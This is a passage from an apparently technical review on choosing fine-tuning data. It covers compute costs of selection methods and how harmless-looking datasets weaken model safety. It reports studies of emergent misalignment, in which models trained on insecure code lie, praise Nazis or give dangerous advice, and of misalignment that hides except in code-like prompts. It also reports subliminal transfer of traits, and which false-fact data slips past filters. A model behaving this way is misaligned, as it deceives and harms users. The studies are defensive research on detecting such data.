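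In *HARP*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combine scoring with small ablations. They divide the pool into groups of similar examples, train briefly on a few representative groups, and estimate the value of the other groups from their similarity to the ones they tested. Across 36 combinations of base model, dataset and test, the more cautious version of their method averaged 64.2, compared with 56.7 for a random 10,000 examples, 54.7 for the full datasets and 51.6 for LESS.

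The comparison with random selection is uneven because that version of HARP chose a median of only 1,087 examples. Training on some of these datasets damages a strong base model. Qwen3 8B scored 75.2 on GSM before fine-tuning. After training on examples from the noisy Self-Instruct dataset, it scored 76.2 with HARP's selection and 16.8 with the strongest competing method's selection. Training on so little data may have protected the model, regardless of which examples HARP chose. Training on a random sample of about 1,000 examples would test this.

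### Random selection at equal compute

A method that needs to read the whole pool should also beat a random sample that uses the same total compute. Ivison and colleagues estimate that a model with $P$ parameters needs about $2P$ operations to read a token and $6P$ to train on it. If all examples have similar lengths, the cost of scoring a pool of $M$ examples, relative to training on $n$ of them for $E$ passes, is

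$$\frac{2PM}{6PEn} = \frac{M}{3En}$$

Choosing 10,000 examples from a pool of 5.8 million takes about 97 times as much compute as training on them for two passes. Choosing 326,000 takes about three times as much as training on them, so a developer could use the same total compute to train on roughly 1.3 million random examples. Ivison and colleagues found that RDS+ became worthwhile at around 326,000 examples. At that size it matched training on the whole pool, and with more than a million examples it did better.

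By the same estimate, having a 70-billion-parameter model read an example takes about one and a half times as much compute as training an 8-billion-parameter model on it for two passes, not counting the rating prompt and the written verdict. That compute is easier to justify if many training runs will use the ratings. Hidden-state selection can use a smaller model than the one it chooses data for, and Ivison and colleagues still got strong results that way.

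### The best data depends on the student

Scores are less reusable if different models need different data. Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning*, had two large models answer 12,000 mathematics problems. For each problem, they identified the answer that the smaller model to be trained, the student, found more likely and the one it found less likely. They then trained students on one set or the other and counted which set gave the better score on each of ten tests (the remaining tests were ties):

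| Student | Likely better, one pass | Unlikely better, one pass | Likely better, five passes | Unlikely better, five passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 10 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 10 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 8 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 9 | 1 | 1 | 9 |

After one pass through the training data, every student did better with likely answers. After five passes, the two largest students did better on most tests with unlikely answers, because they could learn more from them. Smaller students trained on unlikely answers often repeated the question or got stuck partway through a solution. A short trial would therefore have led to the wrong choice of data for the two largest students.

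The students differ in more than size, since the 7-billion-parameter one already specialized in mathematics. The two Qwen3 models give a cleaner comparison and show the same pattern. Each reported score also comes from whichever of up to 20 checkpoints scored highest on the test itself, so small differences between scores mean little.

Which examples to remove also depends on how many there are. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning*, measured difficulty by the length of the worked solution. With few examples, removing the hardest 10% improved a small model's mathematics score. With many examples, removing the easiest 10% helped instead. They argue that a model can't learn hard problems properly from a few examples, while easy ones don't prepare it for hard tests however many there are. A stronger base model could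 also benefit from a wider range of difficulty.

This may explain why Harada and colleagues, who trained on only 1,000 examples from each dataset, found that text to which the base model already assigned high probability gave the largest gains. Choosing data this way could fail for a large model and a large mixture.

In the 460 runs from Chen and colleagues, the value of whole sources also seemed to change with model size. Fewer of the Tülu 3 sources had much influence on the 7-billion-parameter models than on the half-billion-parameter ones. The results at 3 billion parameters were fairly similar to those at 7 billion, so a 3-billion-parameter model would be a safer stand-in for the 7-billion-parameter model than a half-billion-parameter one.

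## Datasets that look harmless and weaken safety

A dataset can raise a chat model's benchmark scores and contain almost nothing objectionable, yet make the model more willing to do harm. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2 7B on the English part of OpenAssistant. Its score on a test of multi-turn chat rose from 38 to 67, while a judge model's rating of how evil its answers were rose from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. The second change is small, but a developer who ran only the chat test would have seen only the improvement. About 2 to 3% of OpenAssistant is toxic, so a content filter could have found part of the cause. Other datasets do similar damage without containing anything such a filter would flag.

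### Refusals lost in ordinary fine-tuning

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, took two chat models that already refused most harmful requests and trained them for one pass on Alpaca or Dolly. GPT-4 then graded their answers to 330 harmful instructions from 1 to 5. The table shows how often the answers got the worst grade:

| Model | Training data | Before | After |
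|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

These models had already learned to refuse harmful requests, which a pretrained model has not. For a developer who starts from a pretrained model, the equivalent risk is that other datasets in the mixture counteract the safety data.

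He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, looked for the examples responsible. They first removed malicious prompts and refusals from Alpaca, then searched the rest for examples whose gradients or hidden states resembled those of harmful answers. They trained Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 examples at a time, and GPT-3.5 judged its answers to 520 harmful requests:

| The 100 training examples | Harmful answers |
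|---|---|
| Random | 13.0% |
| Random, with the answers rewritten as lists | 55.5% |
| Random requests for lists | 39.4% |
| Random mathematics | 56.3% |
| Gradients closest to harmful answers | 66.5% |
| Hidden states closest to harmful answers | 71.0% |
| Openly harmful examples | 65.8% |

The second row is the most informative because the team changed only the format of the answers, and the rate quadrupled. The team suggests that safety training acts mainly on the first few words of an answer. A model that has learned to open with "1." may be less likely to open with an apology.

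Scores on an ordinary benchmark would hardly have distinguished the harmful examples from the others. When He and colleagues repeated the selection on GSM's training problems, training on the 100 problems closest to harmful answers led to 21.0% accuracy on GSM and a harmful-answer rate of 53.4%. Training on the 100 furthest away led to 19.2% accuracy and a harmful-answer rate of 19.4%.

### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

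In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior can make it behave badly in general, an effect they named emergent misalignment. Their main dataset had 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't warned about. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes how models trained on this data praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

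The original study had two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Neither made the models broadly misaligned in the original tests. The researchers' explanation was that insecure code implies bad intent only when the user hasn't asked for it.

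The size of the effect depends heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the original rate of 20% came from eight questions chosen after the fact for their interesting answers. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. With 240 new prompts, they found the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of twelve open models showed it under both training seeds, and both of those had more than 200 billion parameters. In five of the seven runs with the effect, stopping training early avoided it and kept at least 90% of the coding skill. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports a loss of alignment in all four model families it tested, and its two open models also had more than 200 billion parameters.

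That size threshold does not apply to other data. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, trained the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 on wrong answers to mathematics problems. Its replies to unrelated questions were misaligned 4% of the time when the training answers were slightly wrong and over 60% of the time when they were the most absurd. Answers did more harm the more clearly the model had identified them as false before training.

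They also made datasets that each taught a single false fact and tested whether filters would flag the examples. A safety classifier flagged at most 2.2% of the examples in any dataset, and GPT-4o, prompted to score harm, flagged at most 1.2%. Both flagged 76% to 99% of openly bad medical and financial advice. A judge model that checked facts instead of harm would presumably have caught more of the false examples, but developers seldom check a whole dataset that way.

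The form of the data matters as well as its subject. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), web documents about villains and domination did not cause emergent misalignment, but instruction-response pairs that a model wrote from the same material did. It is not yet clear whether the question-and-answer format or the model's phrasing is responsible.

### How a mixture hides the damage

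In a real mixture, insecure code would be diluted by a lot of good data, which seems reassuring. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations in various proportions. Even when trained on a mixture that was 90% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time.

The team then asked the same questions with a system message that told the model to format its answer as a Python string. GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers rose to 22.3% when only 20% of the training data was insecure code, and GPT-4.1's rose to 31.2%. Training on the good data had made the models behave well in ordinary conversation, but not in contexts that resembled the bad examples. The control in which users asked for insecure code has a similar weakness, since GPT-4.1 trained on it gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the prompts looked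 like its training data.

Removing only part of a bad source can also give misleading results. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), removing 20% of the harmful examples lowered the misalignment rate by 5 points or raised it by 10, depending on which examples were removed.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, a student model picks up a teacher model's trait from training data that doesn't mention it. For example, the teacher is told to love cats and then continues lists of random numbers. Software discards any output that contains anything except numbers. A student trained on the remaining lists sometimes names the cat as its favorite animal, though no reader or judge model could find the cause in the data.

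Cloud and colleagues found that this works only if the teacher and student have the same base model or very similar ones. One proposed explanation is that a model's parameters link unrelated words, so training the student to imitate the teacher's slightly unusual choice of digits also makes it more likely to say "cat". A different base model would have different links. The risk is therefore greatest for developers who generate training data with a model closely related to the one they will train on it.

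The effect is also fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, reproduced it with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters, but it disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the system message. One student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the message used in training, but in 12.9% with no message. These results come from small open models. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Nief and colleagues could not determine which training method that service uses, so training all the parameters may not fully prevent the effect.

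### Comparing gradients with those of unsafe answers

If the text of an example doesn't reveal the harm, the change it makes to the model might. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, score each training example by how closely its gradient matches the gradients of unsafe answers, the same principle as LESS with a different target. Their contribution is to make this fast enough for a full SFT mixture:

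1. A reference model reads the example, and software calculates gradients for only the last four of its transformer blocks, the repeated units that make up the network.
2. A random projection compresses each layer's gradient to a grid of 32 by 32 numbers, which roughly preserves the similarity between examples.
3. The method keeps only two lists of 32 numbers, $u_\ell$ and $v_\ell$, whose products best reproduce the grid, so it stores 64 numbers per layer instead of 1,024.

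The similarity between a training example $z$ and an unsafe answer $z'$ is then

$$s(z, z') = \sum_{\ell} \bigl(u_\ell(z)\cdot u_\ell(z')\bigr)\,\bigl(v_\ell(z)\cdot v_\ell(z')\bigr)$$

where the sum runs over the selected layers. Processing all 939,343 examples in the Tülu 3 mixture took about an hour on eight H100 GPUs, roughly 4% of the compute for one SFT run of the 8-billion-parameter Tülu model.

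The team first tried the method on the insecure-code data. They collected harmful answers to non-coding questions from two models that had already trained on insecure code, then scored 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure examples against those answers. The separation score is the probability that a random insecure example ranks above a random secure one, so 0.5 is chance:

| Model that supplies the gradients | Before training on insecure code | After |
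|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Coder 32B | 0.552 | 0.604 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.431 | 0.865 |

The Mistral result is striking, but a developer who screens data before training has only the model in the "before" column, where both scores are close to chance. The method also failed badly in one test across models. When the trained Qwen model scored the examples against Mistral's harmful answers, the separation was 0.247, so secure code usually ranked as the more dangerous. For emergent misalignment, the method can help trace a problem after it appears, but there is little evidence that it can predict one.

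### SafeTulu and the judge filter

Weakened refusals were easier to predict. Reddy and colleagues used the small model Qwen3 0.6B, with no special training, to score every Tülu 3 example by comparing it with 43,469 unsafe answers from a public safety dataset. They removed the highest-scoring 20% of examples and named the rest SafeTulu.

For comparison, Qwen3 8B read each prompt and answer and rated them from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe), and the team removed the worst 20%. Other versions removed a random 20%, or used the gradient method of He and colleagues. The team trained each model with three seeds and ran two automated attack tests, one that uses a single message and one that spreads the request over a conversation. The table shows how often the single-message attack succeeded, in percent:

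| Training data | Qwen3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Olmo 2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of Tülu 3 | 47.7 | 38.0 | 48.3 | 11.7 |
| Random 20% removed | 52.0 | 40.0 | 48.0 | 9.7 |
| Judge filter | 47.3 | 39.0 | 46.3 | 8.7 |
| Method of He and colleagues | 46.3 | 35.3 | 49.0 | 9.3 |
| SafeTulu | 37.0 | 30.3 | 41.3 | 7.0 |

SafeTulu had the lowest rate on every model. It also had the lowest rate on the conversation attack, 3 to 7 points below the full data. The paper's headline reduction of "up to 22%" is relative and refers to Qwen, whose rate fell by 10.7 points. The random control matters because random removal alone accounts for 2 of the 4.7 points by which the rate fell on the 8-billion-parameter model.

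The filter removed 20% of the mixture, but the judge probably rated only about 5% of it as less safe than the rest. The filter removed between 15.4% and 15.7% of each of seven quite different sources, from mathematics to tables. A random draw settled ties at the cutoff, so the judge probably gave nearly all the examples in these sources the same safe rating, and chance decided which ones to drop.

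A test with other cutoffs on Llama 3.2 1B supports this. With 5% or 10% of the data removed, the two filters were 1.3 points apart, which could be chance. The judge filter did best at 10%, with an attack success rate of 35.0%, and the gradient filter did best at 20%, with 30.3%. With 40% removed, both did worse than no filter. The gradient filter seems to have an advantage because it finds more examples worth removing. A stronger judge model, or one with a finer scale, might narrow the gap.

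The safer models lost little measured ability. On six tests of knowledge, instruction following, mathematics and code, Llama and Olmo models trained on SafeTulu scored within 2.3 points of those trained on the full mixture. Qwen improved on all six, but it also did so when a random 20% of the data was removed, and its scores with the full mixture varied widely between seeds. Refusals of harmless requests changed by less than 4 points, so the models did not become safer by refusing everything. But none of these tests measures open-ended chat, and the filter removed 19% of WildChat and 32% of No Robots.

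### What the gradient filter removed

The gradient filter removed 7.9% of NuminaMath but 19.4% of the OpenMathInstruct 2 problems, although the two sources look similar. Within NuminaMath, it removed solutions containing a Python error at 1.7 times the usual rate. It also tended to remove arithmetic word problems and simple requests to write a Python function, while keeping algebra and calculus. One interpretation is that short, direct tasks teach a model to comply immediately. Reddy and colleagues call these patterns suggestive and didn't test whether any of them causes harm.

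Surprisingly, the SafeTulu filter removed about 40% of the examples in each of the mixture's two largest safety sources, including some plain refusals. A refusal shares its prompt and some vocabulary with a harmful answer, which may be enough to make their gradients similar. He et al. found a related problem when they scored examples only by similarity to harmful answers. Training on the 100 lowest-scoring Alpaca examples weakened safety as much as training on the 100 highest-scoring ones. Subtracting similarity to safe answers from the score fixed this. The rate of harmful answers was then 3.8% after training on the lowest-scoring examples and 66.5% after training on the highest-scoring ones. The SafeTulu filter doesn't subtract similarity to safe answers, so adding that step would be an obvious next experiment.

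The paper acknowledges that it tested general safety but no specific fault such as flattery, and that it used only one set of unsafe answers. It also reports no results on harmful requests made without an attack, where losing so much refusal data would matter most.

### Persona vectors

Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed in 2025, offer a less expensive way to flag data before training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains the idea. A trait such as dishonesty corresponds to a direction in the model's internal activations, and software can find that direction from a plain description of the trait. The score for a training example is

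$$I(x, y) = v \cdot \bigl[a(x, y) - a(x, y')\bigr]$$

Here $v$ is the direction for the trait, $a$ is the model's activation, $y$ is the answer in the dataset and $y'$ is the answer the model would have given to the same prompt $x$. A high score means the dataset's answer shows more of the trait than the model's own answer.

Kowal and colleagues took 142 seconds to score 1,000 examples this way, compared with 1,161 seconds for a standard gradient method. Leaving out the model's own answer reduced the time to 57 seconds. On OpenAssistant, training on the 5% of the data that this simplest version rated safest gave the same chat score as training on the whole dataset, 67, and lowered the evil score from 2.3 to 0.8. The simplest version sometimes failed completely on mathematics with deliberate mistakes, where the harm has little to do with the subject of the data, and the gradient methods were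 more reliable.

Knowing that an example shows a trait is not enough to predict how much damage the example will do. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues taught a model the same false facts either as bare assertions or as part of a coherent story. Persona vectors scored both versions as about equally dishonest, but the bare assertions caused more misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. Persona vectors also require a developer to choose the traits in advance.

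*DataShield* (2026) applies a similar idea to refusals, using a direction that separates complying from refusing. Models trained on the 1,000 examples with the lowest scores were safer than before fine-tuning.

### What an ablation has to measure

A source ablation reveals only the harm its tests cover. *Olmo 3*'s add-one table has no safety column, so it would not have shown the 18-point loss from removing Tülu 3's safety data. Each run needs at least three kinds of safety prompt: plain harmful requests, the same requests under attack, and harmless requests that sound dangerous. The last kind shows whether a model has become safer or merely refuses more. Searching for refusal phrases is a poor way to score the answers. In the Alpaca experiment, it counted 94.6% of the answers as harmful, while the judge counted 71.0%.

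To catch emergent misalignment, a developer also needs open-ended questions unrelated to the source, and should choose them before seeing the results. The developer should ask each question both in plain form and with the source's formatting and system message. Detecting rare faults takes many answers. After GPT-4o was trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 good conversations, 0.41% of its answers were still misaligned when the prompt resembled code, so a developer would need about 560 answers for a 90% chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer.

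Training a model on one dataset at a time is useful for finding datasets that weaken safety because there is no good data to hide the problem, though it is a poor guide to a dataset's value in a mixture. The final mixture still needs its own tests, on a model trained with the same method and number of passes as the real run, since both can change the result.

Random controls and several seeds matter even more for safety than for ability. The 13% average for random Alpaca examples had a standard deviation of 8.6 points over five runs, so two runs would typically differ by around 10 points even when the team chose the data the same way.

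A source that fails may still be worth keeping, especially if it supplies most of the mathematics or code. Its answers may only need a different format, or the mixture may need more refusals. When Qi and colleagues added 500 safety examples to Alpaca, GPT-3.5's rate of harmful answers fell from 31.8% to 19.7%, which undid nearly half the damage. Adding 1,000 did not lower the rate further.
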